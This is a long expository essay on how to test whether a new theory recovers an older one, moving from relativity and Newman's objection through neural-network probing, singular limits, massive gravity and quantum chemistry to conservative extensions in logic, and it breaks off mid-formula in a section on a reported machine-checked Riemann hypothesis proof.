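A quantity in an unfamiliar theory may not match the established quantity of the same name. In Newton's mechanics mass is conserved, whereas in relativity a body loses mass when it gives off energy. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn held that the two concepts of mass differ even at low speeds, where physicists can measure both in the same way. On this view, the low-speed limit of relativity produces equations that look like Newton's but are about different quantities.

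Testing whether relativity recovers the conservation of mass requires only a rule that connects the theory's mass to the reading of a balance. Burning hydrogen to make a kilogram of water releases about 16 million joules. By E = mc², the water weighs about 0.2 micrograms less than the gases that formed it, a difference of less than one part in five billion. A chemist's balance cannot detect this, so relativity recovers the conservation of mass within the accuracy of the old measurements.

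More than one way of matching a theory's quantities to measurable ones may recover the established results. Many older textbooks defined relativistic mass as m/√(1 − v²/c²), which grows with speed, while most physicists now use only m, the mass at rest. At the Earth's orbital speed the two differ by five parts in a billion, so either could be matched to Newton's mass. At 90 per cent of the speed of light they differ by a factor of 2.3. An evaluator has to know which one a paper uses before checking any prediction outside the range the established results cover.

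### Newman's objection

Without restrictions on the mapping, almost any theory will fit almost anything. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning how things are related and not what they are like in themselves. *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes the theorem behind Newman's objection: for any structure you like, any collection of things with the right number of members has a system of relations with that structure.

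The proof works by pairing objects. For example, we can assign each of the eight planets to one of eight teacups. We then say that one cup "outranks" another if its planet orbits farther from the Sun, and give each cup the "distance" and "period" of its planet. Under these definitions, the teacups obey Kepler's third law. The pairing could fail only if there were too few cups, so the claim that the cups have this structure conveys nothing about them except their number.

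*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), a blog post, applies the same reasoning to whole scientific theories. If a theory's only content is that *some* quantities exist which are related in a certain way and lead to certain observations, it amounts to little more than a prediction of those observations. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) distinguishes this reading, on which structural knowledge reduces to a claim about how many things there are, from one on which the theory picks out a definite structure of relations and is highly informative. The second reading applies when something outside the theory determines which relations it is about, as telescopes and clocks do for the planets.

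The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B, while a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states. If "A" means the rock's first or third state and "B" its second or fourth, the rock has run the program. Critics replied that a real computer would also have responded correctly if given other inputs, and this mapping doesn't specify what the rock would have done with them.

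Researchers sometimes test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm by learning a mapping from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables. They then alter that activity and check that the output changes as the algorithm requires. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the mapping is unrestricted. In the paper's experiments, even networks with random weights got nearly perfect scores, and the learned mappings also worked on data that the researchers had not used to fit them. Freezing the mapping and testing it on new cases is therefore not always enough. The mapping also has to be simple enough that it cannot produce a match by itself when the theory is wrong.

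### Why accurate predictions do not settle the variables

Even a theory that predicts every observation correctly can be written in more than one set of variables. Suppose a cup of tea is u degrees warmer than the room, and u shrinks according to du/dt = −u/10, with time in minutes. Someone else might describe the tea by w = u², which shrinks according to dw/dt = −w/5, and predict the same thermometer readings by taking the square root of w.

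Lagemann, Lagemann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Dynamics from Sparse Cross-Sectional Snapshots*, prove in general that infinitely many sets of hidden variables predict the same observations. Let z be a list of hidden variables that change according to dz/dt = h(z), and let F(z) be the observation they produce. Any smooth, invertible function φ gives new variables φ(z), which change at the rate Dφ·h(z), where Dφ is the matrix of φ's derivatives. Undoing φ and then applying F gives the same observation, F(z), and there are infinitely many choices of φ.

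In linear models, the remaining freedom can be counted. *The Continuous Latent Ornstein--Uhlenbeck Dynamics Framework* (2026), which presents a statistical method for repeated categorical data, notes that mixing a model's R hidden variables involves R² free numbers, or sixteen for four variables. Conventions that tie the hidden variables to particular measurements and fix their scale remove this freedom, much as calibration does for temperature.

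Some features are the same in every description. An invertible change of variables keeps the number of independent variables, and a motion that repeats every twelve years does so in any coordinates. Periods are therefore especially useful for testing an unfamiliar theory, since measuring them takes only a clock. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a neural network trained on simulated orbits without physical labels. The frequencies in the network's internal variables varied as the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law.

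### Variables that nobody could name

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues at Columbia University recorded videos of nine physical systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. They trained a neural network to predict the next frames, then estimated how many independent variables its internal description contained. They used another network to compress the description to that number of variables. One frame had 49,152 numbers, but the state of a double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from another, can be described with only four: the angle and angular velocity of each arm.

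Columbia Engineering (2022) reports that a program estimated the number of variables needed to describe a double pendulum at 4.7. Two of the four resulting variables roughly matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but different ones. This is expected if prediction determines the variables only up to an invertible change.

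The four variables contained much of the familiar information in a scrambled form. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to convert them into standard quantities, and it recovered the arms' angles to within about 10 degrees on average. When they gave it four variables from a simpler, linear compression instead, the errors were between 17 and 46 degrees. The network that found the variables had made predictions, but the variables have no units and an expert still has to give them a meaning, as Kramer pointed out in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary published with the journal version in 2022.

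The count was also less impressive than it seemed, because it relied on knowledge of mechanics that the program was supposed to do without. Big Think's *No, AI did not discover a new type of physics* objected that the raw estimates were 4.71 for the double pendulum and 5.34 for a version with springs, where the right answers are 4 and 6. Chen and colleagues got the right answers by rounding to the nearest even number, since positions and velocities come in pairs. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reran the method and got 3.52 and 4.46, so the same rounding would have given 4 instead of 6 for the version with springs. The 2024 paper's own method gave 4.02 and 6.00.

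### Restrictions that narrow the choice

One helpful restriction is to require a simple relation between the hidden variables and the observations. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) considers hidden variables that produce the observations through polynomials, under a technical condition that ensures no information is lost. Any two sets of hidden variables that fit the same data then differ only by a linear change and a shift. For a single variable, they differ as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, so two calibration points are enough to convert between them.

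Requiring the same mapping in every experiment also helps, as with the gases. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) studies a model of how cells respond to different treatments. If the mapping from hidden variables to observations is the same under all treatments, and the model's other assumptions hold, the observations determine some of the variables except for their order, scale and zero point. Others can still be replaced by linear combinations of one another.

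A restriction on the mapping can also be wrong. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that researchers cannot learn from data without built-in assumptions and can only choose which to make. It gives the example of a model that must obey an exact symmetry. If a detector's limited resolution breaks that symmetry in the measurements, the model cannot represent them. So an evaluator should restrict the mapping for reasons independent of the theory under test and allow for the imperfections of the instruments.

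### Does a network that predicts orbits contain Newton's law?

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses planetary motion to study a system that predicts well but whose variables are unknown. The researchers trained a neural network on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force and searched for a formula that described the forces it predicted.

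The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so it did not depend on distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network relied on piecemeal rules of thumb.

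However, the extra training may have destroyed the information it was meant to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but left the network unchanged. They fitted one linear formula to convert its internal activity into forces, and tested the formula on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits. The correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 after the kind of retraining that Vafa and colleagues had used. A linear formula applied directly to the network's inputs reached only 0.45, so the network's own processing contributed to the result. The equation they extracted contained Newton's 1/r², but also a leftover term that depended on distance and mass, so it did not match the law exactly.

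The same experiments show how a flexible mapping inflates a score. When Internò and colleagues refitted the linear formula at every time step, the correlation rose to 0.96, although the network had not changed. In a simulation of exploding stars, the networks predicted the explosions badly, and a fixed linear formula for extracting the energy of the gas from them had an average error of 140 per cent. Retraining the whole network cut this error to 18 per cent. An evaluator who looked only at the retrained network would have wrongly concluded that the original had learned the energy of the gas.

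In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation of the original failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network was given. They then looked for linear formulas that would extract either the force or the geometry of the orbit.

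| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network restricted to the immediate past learned to represent forces, as in Newton's theory. One with a long memory represented ellipses, as in Kepler's, and made more accurate predictions. For a single planet and a Sun of known mass, neither set of variables is more correct, because the planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on that ellipse, and vice versa. The difference would matter if another planet came close, because forces add up but the orbit would no longer be an ellipse.

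All three groups knew they were looking for Newton's force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires knowing which quantity to look for, which limits its use with a theory whose concepts are new. Probing can show whether a known quantity is present in some form, but it cannot identify a quantity that nobody has thought of.

### Testing responses instead of variables

An evaluator can avoid much of the difficulty of matching quantities by changing a physical condition and checking the response. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested six video-generating models this way. They trained the models on simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, then altered the shaking halfway through and compared the lamp motion the models generated with the correct motion. Five of the models each followed at least 53 of 63 such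 changes, and the sixth followed 27. The test only required converting pixels to millimetres, whatever variables the models used internally.

The test could also detect a fairly subtle law. A real pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, and its period is 7.1 per cent longer at an amplitude of 60 degrees than at 10. Five models reproduced this lengthening, although it accounted for less than one per cent of the motion in their training videos.

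The result depended on how the researchers described the starting conditions. Given a single image of the lamp at 60 degrees, only one model usually made it swing correctly. Another left the lamp hanging motionless in mid-air, but produced the correct swing, including the longer period, when given two seconds of video ending in the same position. An evaluator using only the image would have concluded that this model lacked the law, when it had failed to work out the lamp's state from one picture.

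## How is a limit taken, and when does the calculation mislead?

After choosing a mapping, an evaluator can calculate what the new theory predicts in the old theory's domain. Usually they make some quantity small and expand the new theory's equations in powers of it. The calculation can mislead them into thinking that the theory recovers an established result when it doesn't, or that it fails to recover one when it does.

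### From "let c go to infinity" to a number

The first step in taking a limit is to find a ratio without units that varies between real situations, such as v/c in relativity. Physicists sometimes say that relativity turns into Newton's mechanics as c goes to infinity, but this is not yet a limit, because the speed of light is a constant and its numerical value depends on the units. It is about 300 million in metres per second and 1 in light years per year.

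The second step is to say what stays fixed as that ratio shrinks. Suppose one observer assigns an event the time t and the distance x. In relativity, an observer moving at speed v assigns it the time

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

whereas in Newton's physics t′ = t. On a train 300 metres long that moves at 30 metres per second, the term vx/c² is at most a ten-trillionth of a second. But for an event in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, a walking pace of one metre per second changes the time by three days. A small v/c is not enough if x can be as large as one likes. Manfredi (2013), in *Non-relativistic limits of Maxwell's equations*, avoids the problem by choosing a typical length L and a typical time T for the situation, and requiring L/T to be much smaller than c.

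Next, the evaluator expands the prediction in powers of the small ratio, keeps the first terms and bounds the rest. In the earlier expansion of kinetic energy, the proportional correction to ½mv² begins with ¾b, where b = v²/c². The later coefficients are all smaller than ¾, so the whole correction is less than ¾b/(1 − b), which is less than b at any speed below half that of light.

The last step is to compare the bound with the accuracy of the established result. If experimenters have measured kinetic energies to one part in a thousand, relativity agrees with Newton's formula within that accuracy at speeds up to about 9,500 kilometres per second, where b reaches a thousandth.

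### Two low-speed limits of electromagnetism

One theory can have several limits, depending on which quantities stay fixed. In 1973 Michel Le Bellac and Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond showed that Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism have two different low-speed limits. In the SI units they used, the speed of light c satisfies c² = 1/(ε₀μ₀), where ε₀ governs the strength of electric forces and μ₀ that of magnetic forces. If c goes to infinity while ε₀ stays fixed, μ₀ goes to zero and magnetic forces disappear, but if μ₀ stays fixed, magnetic forces remain.

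Manfredi objects that a physical result should not depend on a choice of units, and derives both limits from two dimensionless numbers:

β = L/(Tc) and α = ε₀E/(ρL)

Here E is a typical electric field and ρ a typical density of charge. In a plasma, a gas of charged particles, α is small when the positive and negative charges almost cancel over the distance L. With every quantity measured in its typical units, two of Maxwell's equations become

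∇ × E = −β ∂B/∂t

∇ × B = (β/α) J + β ∂E/∂t

where B is the magnetic field, J is the electric current, and ∇ × measures how strongly a field circulates around a point. The first equation describes induction, in which a changing magnetic field produces an electric one. According to the second, both currents and changing electric fields produce magnetic fields. Manfredi then expands E and B in powers of β.

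| | Electric limit | Magnetic limit |
|---|---|---|
| What is small | β only | β and α, in a fixed ratio |
| Relative strength of the fields | E much larger than cB | E much smaller than cB |
| Effect that drops out | Changing magnetic fields produce electric fields | Changing electric fields produce magnetic fields |
| Example of what is lost | Transformers | The charging of a capacitor |

The electric limit also loses the force between two current-carrying wires, because that force is proportional to β². An evaluator who took only this limit would wrongly conclude that Maxwell's theory fails to recover what André-Marie Ampère measured in the 1820s. *A Bicycle Built for Two* (2008) points out that neither limit keeps the full equations. Light is missing from both because each limit drops one of the two effects that an electromagnetic wave needs. The limits are still useful, and De Montigny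 and Rousseaux note in *On the electrodynamics of moving bodies at low velocities* that much of the technology that doesn't involve waves relies on them.

β need not involve the speed of any object. A transformer one metre across running at 50 cycles per second has a β of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. A ten-centimetre phone transmitting at three billion cycles per second has a β of 1 even when it is lying on a table, so neither limit applies to it.

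### Newton's laws from quantum mechanics

Textbooks often say that quantum mechanics turns into classical mechanics as the reduced Planck constant, ħ, goes to zero. Because ħ is fixed, the quantity that varies has to be ħ/S, where S is the system's typical action (roughly its momentum multiplied by the distance over which it moves). Rosaler (2015), in *"Formal" vs. "Empirical" Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction*, complains that writers rarely specify S, which leaves it unclear when ħ counts as small.

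The usual derivation relies on a theorem that Paul Ehrenfest proved in 1927. A quantum particle has no exact position, only a wave packet that gives the probability of finding it in each place. Ehrenfest showed that the average position ⟨q⟩ of a particle of mass m obeys

m d²⟨q⟩/dt² = ⟨F(q)⟩

where F is the force. This looks like Newton's second law, but the right-hand side is the average of the force over the whole packet, while Newton's law requires the force at the average position. The two are equal if the force is constant or proportional to distance. For a force proportional to the cube of the distance, a symmetric packet centred at distance a with standard deviation σ feels an average force 1 + 3σ²/a² times as large as Newton's law requires. The error is 3 per cent if σ is a tenth of a, but if σ equals a the force is four times too large.

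So the theorem gives Newton's motion only for narrow packets, and neither the theorem nor a small ħ guarantees that packets are narrow. As *The Geometry of Reduction* explains, the uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the product of the spreads in position and momentum, but no maximum. *The quasiclassical realms of this quantum universe* (2008) adds that averages are not enough to define classical behaviour. For example, a ball equally likely to be on the left or the right of a room has an average position in the middle, even though it would not be found there.

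For many objects the packet does stay narrow. Park, in *Quantum Chaos, Measurement, and the Many Faces of Correspondence*, calculates that a free one-kilogram particle with an initial spread of 10⁻¹⁰ metres would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ years to spread to one metre. Chaotic motion is different, because small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If they grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a time τ, the packet spreads over the whole system in roughly

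τ ln(S/ħ)

Saturn's moon Hyperion tumbles chaotically, with τ about 100 days and S/ħ about 10⁵⁸. From these values, Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, gets a time of 37 years. Because the time depends on the logarithm of S/ħ, ten times as much action would add only 230 days. Hyperion is far older than 37 years. If nothing disturbed the moon, its quantum state would cover many orientations at once, but astronomers see only one.

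The order of the limits matters because a small enough ħ/S keeps the packet narrow for any fixed length of time, but the packet eventually spreads out if ħ/S is held fixed. An evaluator can avoid choosing an order by using the real moon's values.

Physicists explain Hyperion's behaviour by *decoherence*, the loss of interference between parts of a quantum state through contact with the surroundings. Berry estimates that one photon of sunlight is more than enough to destroy the interference between Hyperion's orientations, and that a photon strikes it about every 10⁻³⁰ seconds. Decoherence divides the spread-out state into narrow packets. *Interpretation Neutrality in the Classical Domain of Quantum Theory* uses a version of Ehrenfest's theorem that includes the effect of the surroundings. In this version, the average position approximately follows Newton's laws as long as the spread stays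 small.

Decoherence does not explain why observers see one packet and not the others. Park argues that its role in solving this problem, known as the measurement problem, depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics one accepts. Park also argues that the quantum and classical statistical predictions agree even without decoherence. In a 2005 estimate that Park cites, the quantum and classical averages of the moon Hyperion's dimensionless angular momentum never differ by more than about 5 × 10⁻³⁷.

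### Two overlapping beams of light

The limit of small ħ/S is singular, and Berry uses a simpler case from optics to show what this means. Two beams of light, each of intensity 1 and wavelength λ, travel in opposite directions and overlap. Wave theory gives their combined intensity at position x as

4 cos²(2πx/λ)

which swings between 0 and 4. The older theory of light rays gives 1 + 1 = 2 everywhere. As λ shrinks, the swings become faster but no smaller, so the intensity at a given point does not settle on 2 or on any other value.

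A real detector, however, averages over some width w. Integrating the formula shows that its reading differs from 2 by at most λ/(πw). For green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres and a detector one millimetre wide, the reading is between 1.9998 and 2.0002. The measured quantity therefore has a limit as the dimensionless ratio λ/w goes to zero, even though the intensity at a point does not. According to Berry's *Singular Limits* (2002), Thomas Young gave a similar answer two centuries ago to a critic who thought wave theory would cover walls with bright and dark fringes. Young agreed that the fringes were there but said they were too fine to see.

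### Do singular limits block reduction?

Berry has written that singular limits often "obstruct" the reduction of one theory to another. The philosopher Robert Batterman went further in a 2002 book, concluding that "no reductive relation obtains between" quantum and classical mechanics. Berry is often grouped with Batterman but says that he is not an antireductionist. He holds that quantum mechanics does reduce to classical mechanics once one adds an averaging step, as with the two beams. He also values singular limits because they lead to new physics, such as the wave interference that produces faint extra arcs inside some rainbows.

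Batterman's argument relies on the mathematician Viktor Maslov's method for building a quantum wave from a family of classical trajectories. Chaotic motion folds the family repeatedly, and the method fails when the folds are closer together than a scale set by ħ. Rosaler replies that this shows only that one construction fails, and that physicists have connected classical and quantum mechanics in many ways that do not use it.

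Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, gives a more general reply with a simple example. For each whole number N, the function g_N(x) equals −1 up to x = −1/N, rises in a straight line to +1 at x = 1/N, and stays there. Each of these functions is continuous, but the function they approach as N goes to infinity jumps at zero. The jump seems mysterious if one asks only whether each function is continuous, but not if one compares their values, because g_N differs from the limiting function only within 1/N of zero.

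A magnet of N atoms behaves much like this when the applied field x reverses. The theory gives an exact jump in magnetization only for an infinite magnet, but in a large finite one the magnetization changes so steeply that the difference does not matter in practice. Batterman once wrote of "genuine physical discontinuities" in real systems, although he later accepted that the water in a kettle consists of a finite number of molecules.

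In Butterfield's example, the function equals ½ at x = 1/(2N), however large N is, while the limiting function equals 1 there. The two agree well only if the measurements are too coarse to pick out the narrow strip around zero, so an evaluator has to check how fine the measurements are.

The reply is convincing for magnets and boiling water. Butterfield believes it also covers the limit from quantum to classical mechanics, but does not work out that case. The review *Emergence* (2025) credits Butterfield with showing rigorously that reduction holds in four systems. *From the two notions of paradigm and reduction between theories* (2020) objects that three of the four cases do not involve entire theories.

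Rosaler's own account does not need the singular limit. It builds on the earlier distinction between *formal* reduction, where the old theory is a mathematical limit of the new one, and *empirical* reduction, where the new theory covers the old theory's whole domain. Singular limits may block formal reduction without affecting empirical reduction. To establish empirical reduction, physicists would take one system at a time, such as a golf ball or the Moon, and show that a quantum model follows its observed motion as closely as the classical model does. The quantum model would keep ħ at its actual value and include the system's surroundings.

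With this approach, no single derivation covers every case, and the general argument uses assumptions about decoherence that physicists have proved only in particular models. Still, if an unfamiliar theory has a singular limit, an evaluator should first ask whether anyone has measured the quantity that has no limit.

### A graviton with a very small mass

A limit calculation once seemed to rule out massive gravity, a whole class of theories in which the graviton, the particle that carries the force of gravity, has mass. In a quantum version of Einstein's general relativity, the graviton has no mass. In 1970 Hendrik van Dam and Martinus Veltman, and separately Valentin Zakharov, found that the simplest theory of massive gravity does not give almost the same predictions as general relativity, even if the graviton's mass is tiny.

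Babichev and Deffayet (2013), in *An introduction to the Vainshtein mechanism*, give a short derivation. At distances where the graviton's mass should not matter, the attraction between two objects is proportional to

S·T − k s t

Here S and T describe the energy, momentum and pressure of each object, and s and t are single numbers, called traces, calculated from them. The constant k is ½ if the graviton has no mass and ⅓ if it has any mass at all. For slow-moving bodies, S·T and st are equal. For light, the trace is zero, so the second term vanishes.

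| Relative attraction | No mass (k = ½) | Any mass (k = ⅓) |
|---|---|---|
| Between two slow bodies | ½ | ⅔ |
| Between a slow body and light | 1 | 1 |
| Second row divided by first | 2 | 1.5 |

Experimenters fix the gravitational constant by measuring the attraction between slow bodies, so this is the calibration case, and only the ratio in the last row is a prediction. The massive theory bends light by three quarters (1.5/2) of Einstein's value. For a ray that grazes the Sun, this is about 1.31 seconds of arc instead of 1.75. Astronomers have confirmed Einstein's value to much better than 25 per cent, so the theory seemed to fail the recovery test. The discrepancy arises because a massive graviton has five independent forms of vibration and a massless one has two. One of the extra three attracts matter but not light, however small the graviton's mass.

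In 1972 Arkady Vainshtein pointed out that the calculation was unreliable close to the Sun. It used a linear approximation, which ignores the effect of the gravitational field on itself. In a typical theory of this kind, the next correction is larger or smaller than the main term depending on whether the distance r is below or above

r_V = (r_S ℓ⁴)^(1/5)

where r_S is about three kilometres for the Sun and ℓ is a length that grows as the graviton's mass shrinks. If ℓ is as large as the observable universe's Hubble radius, about 14 billion light years, r_V comes to roughly 400,000 light years. The relative size of the correction is (r_V/r)⁵, so at the edge of the Sun it is more than 10⁶⁰ times the term it corrects. A lighter graviton makes r_V larger still, so the linear calculation gets worse as the mass approaches zero.

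Inside this radius, Vainshtein instead expanded in powers of the graviton's mass. The result is Einstein's theory with a relative correction of about (r/r_V)^(5/2), which is around 10⁻³² at the Sun's edge. The full theory therefore reduces to Einstein's as the graviton's mass goes to zero, even though the linear approximation does not. *The recovery of General Relativity in massive gravity via the Vainshtein mechanism* (2010) concludes that the 1970 results and solar system observations cannot rule out massive gravity.

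But Vainshtein had not shown that the solution near the Sun joins smoothly onto the one far away. David Boulware and Stanley Deser soon pointed out this gap, and physicists took more than 35 years to close it. Whether the two solutions join depends on the theory. Babichev and Deffayet describe one way of giving the graviton a mass that allows a joined solution and another that does not. *Absence of a Vainshtein radius in torsion bigravity* (2020) reports that another theory with a massive graviton has no Vainshtein radius. Boulware and Deser also found an instability in theories of this type, so a theory can have the right limit and still be unacceptable.

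The result can also depend on how fast other quantities go to zero. *The m->0 limit for massive graviton in dS_4 and AdS_4* considers a graviton of mass m in a curved universe, where H measures the curvature. As m and H both go to zero, the theory gives three quarters of Einstein's value if m/H goes to infinity, but the full value if m/H goes to zero. The massless limit is therefore ambiguous unless the behaviour of m/H is specified. Since observations of the Sun agree with Einstein to 1 per cent, the paper concludes that m/H can be at most about 0.1.

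### Two molecules far apart

Chemists also take limits, such as the one in which two molecules are so far apart that they do not affect each other. Their total energy must then equal the sum of their separate energies. A method that satisfies this requirement is called *size-consistent*. The equations of quantum mechanics satisfy it, but chemists can rarely solve them exactly, and some common approximations violate it.

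One of these is truncated configuration interaction. It describes a molecule as a mixture of electron arrangements, but includes only those in which at most two electrons have moved from a reference arrangement to higher orbitals. Garrett, Rose and Mazziotti (2025), in *Size-Consistent Quantum Chemistry on Quantum Computers*, explain why this fails for two distant hydrogen molecules. In a simple model, each molecule is a mixture of its reference arrangement and one in which both of its electrons have moved. A description of the pair must therefore include an arrangement in which all four electrons have moved, which the method leaves out.

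The model can be solved by hand. Let the second arrangement have an energy 2Δ above the first, and let K be the strength with which the two mix. Mixing lowers the energy of one molecule by √(Δ² + K²) − Δ, so it should lower the total energy of N separate molecules by N times this amount. If the method treats all N together, it gives a lowering of only √(Δ² + NK²) − Δ. For hydrogen at its normal bond length, in the smallest standard set of orbitals, Δ is about 494.9 and K about 113.8 kilocalories per mole.

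| Number of molecules | Correct lowering (kcal/mol) | Truncated method (kcal/mol) | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 25.8 | 25.5 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 129 | 117 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 1,291 | 746 | 42% |

Chemists usually want errors below one kilocalorie per mole. The method meets that standard for two molecules but falls far short for ten, so an evaluator who tested only a pair would miss the problem. As N grows, the energy lowering per molecule goes to zero. *Wavefunction-based method for excited-state electron correlations in periodic systems* describes a correction by the chemist John Pople that removes the error for any number of identical, separate two-state systems. The cases in the table are all systems of this kind, so success on them would be no evidence that the correction works for molecules that interact.

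Published calculations show the same failure with more realistic molecules. *Size-Consistent Adiabatic Connection Functionals via Orbital-Based Matrix Interpolation* (2025) calculated the energy of a hydrogen molecule as its atoms move apart, with and without an argon atom 100 ångströms away, more than a hundred times the molecule's normal bond length. The argon should make no difference, but it completely changed the energy curve calculated with a method that was not size-consistent. *Coupled cluster theory for multireference and open-shell molecules* (2026) placed two helium atoms 200 ångströms from a water molecule. A truncated method gave significant errors for all ten states examined, while a coupled cluster method, which builds larger rearrangements from products of smaller ones, gave none.

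A method can also pass this test and still give the wrong energies, because an error that is the same for every molecule does not affect whether the total energy grows in proportion to the number of molecules. Garrett and colleagues used a quantum computer to simulate up to 16 separate hydrogen molecules with one quantum bit each, or up to eight with two bits each. They found that, despite noise in the machine, the energy per molecule hardly depended on the number of molecules. By extrapolation, they estimated that the drift would stay within one kilocalorie per mole for up to 118 molecules with one bit each, or 71 with two. But the energies from the two-bit version were too high by an average of 11.4 kilocalories per mole for each molecule, nearly as much as if the calculation had left out the mixing of arrangements.

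## What does a proof of conservative extension guarantee?

A limit calculation checks one prediction at a time, so a theory that passes may still be wrong about something nobody has calculated. For formal theories, which have exact axioms and rules of inference, logicians can sometimes cover every statement at once by proving that the new theory is a *conservative extension* of the old one. This means that the old theory can already prove every statement in its own vocabulary that the new theory proves.

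Let T be the old theory, and let T⁺ contain all of T's axioms plus some new ones, which may use new terms. T⁺ is conservative over T if, for every statement φ that contains only old terms,

if T⁺ ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ φ

where ⊢ means "proves". It follows that the new axioms cannot introduce a contradiction. A contradictory theory proves every statement, including all those in the old vocabulary, so T would have to be contradictory too.

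Logicians also use a stronger definition, based on models. A model of a theory is a collection of objects that satisfies its axioms. In this sense, T⁺ is conservative if one can turn every model of T into a model of T⁺ by choosing what the new terms refer to, without changing the objects or what the old terms refer to. This property implies the first. If T does not prove φ, then φ is false in some model of T. Interpreting the new terms turns that model into a model of T⁺, and φ is still false there because it contains none of the new terms. So T⁺ cannot prove φ either.

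An extension can be conservative even if some models of the old theory cannot be expanded into models of the larger one. For example, we can add a new name, c, to ordinary arithmetic, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so replacing c with a large enough whole number turns it into a proof in the old theory. The larger theory therefore proves no new statements of ordinary arithmetic. But no whole number is larger than all the others, so the whole numbers cannot be made into a model of the larger theory. An evaluator could accept any arithmetical result derived with c without deciding whether an infinite number makes sense.

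### Harmless additions and a destructive one

The simplest conservative extensions add a definition. If "prime" abbreviates "greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself", one can replace the word with the longer phrase throughout any proof, and the conclusion still follows.

Set theory provides a less obvious example. In ZFC, the standard axioms, there is no set of all sets. The theory NBG, named after John von Neumann, Paul Bernays and Kurt Gödel, adds a second kind of object called a class, including a class of all sets. Yet NBG proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZFC. A model of ZFC becomes a model of NBG when every collection of sets picked out by a formula about sets is counted as a class. (The usual version of NBG also has a strong axiom of choice, which requires a harder argument.) The extension is still useful because NBG needs only finitely many axioms, while ZFC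 needs infinitely many.

A small change to the axioms can destroy this property. Like NBG, Morse–Kelley set theory has sets and classes, but the formula that defines a class may quantify over all classes, not just sets. The theory can then prove that ZFC is consistent, which can be expressed as a statement about sets. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. A newcomer comparing the axioms of NBG and Morse–Kelley would probably not expect the difference to matter.

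In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior introduced a connective, "tonk", with two rules. One may infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". The first rule resembles a rule for "or" and the second a rule for "and", but together they allow one to infer "2 + 2 = 5" from "2 + 2 = 4". Nuel Belnap replied in *Tonk, Plonk and Plink* (1962) that rules can give a new word its meaning only if adding them is conservative. The rules for tonk fail this condition because they allow inferences between old statements that the old rules did not allow.

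Belnap added that whether tonk is a conservative addition depends on the old rules. If they had already allowed any statement to follow from any other, tonk would have been conservative. A proof of conservative extension therefore guarantees only that the new theory adds no errors in the old vocabulary, and any errors already in the old theory remain.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

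If everything the old theory proves is true, then everything a conservative extension proves in the old vocabulary is also true. An evaluator can rely on this without understanding the new terms, but has to trust the proof of conservativeness and check that the old words keep their old meanings.

Mathematicians relied on something similar in November 2026. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model, Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day,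 after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed both this proof and a later 76,000-line version with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The statement itself is short. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … where that sum converges, and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers s. According to the hypothesis, the function is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is ½. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that this is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers. For every n from 1 upwards,

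σ(n) ≤ H + eᴴ ln H

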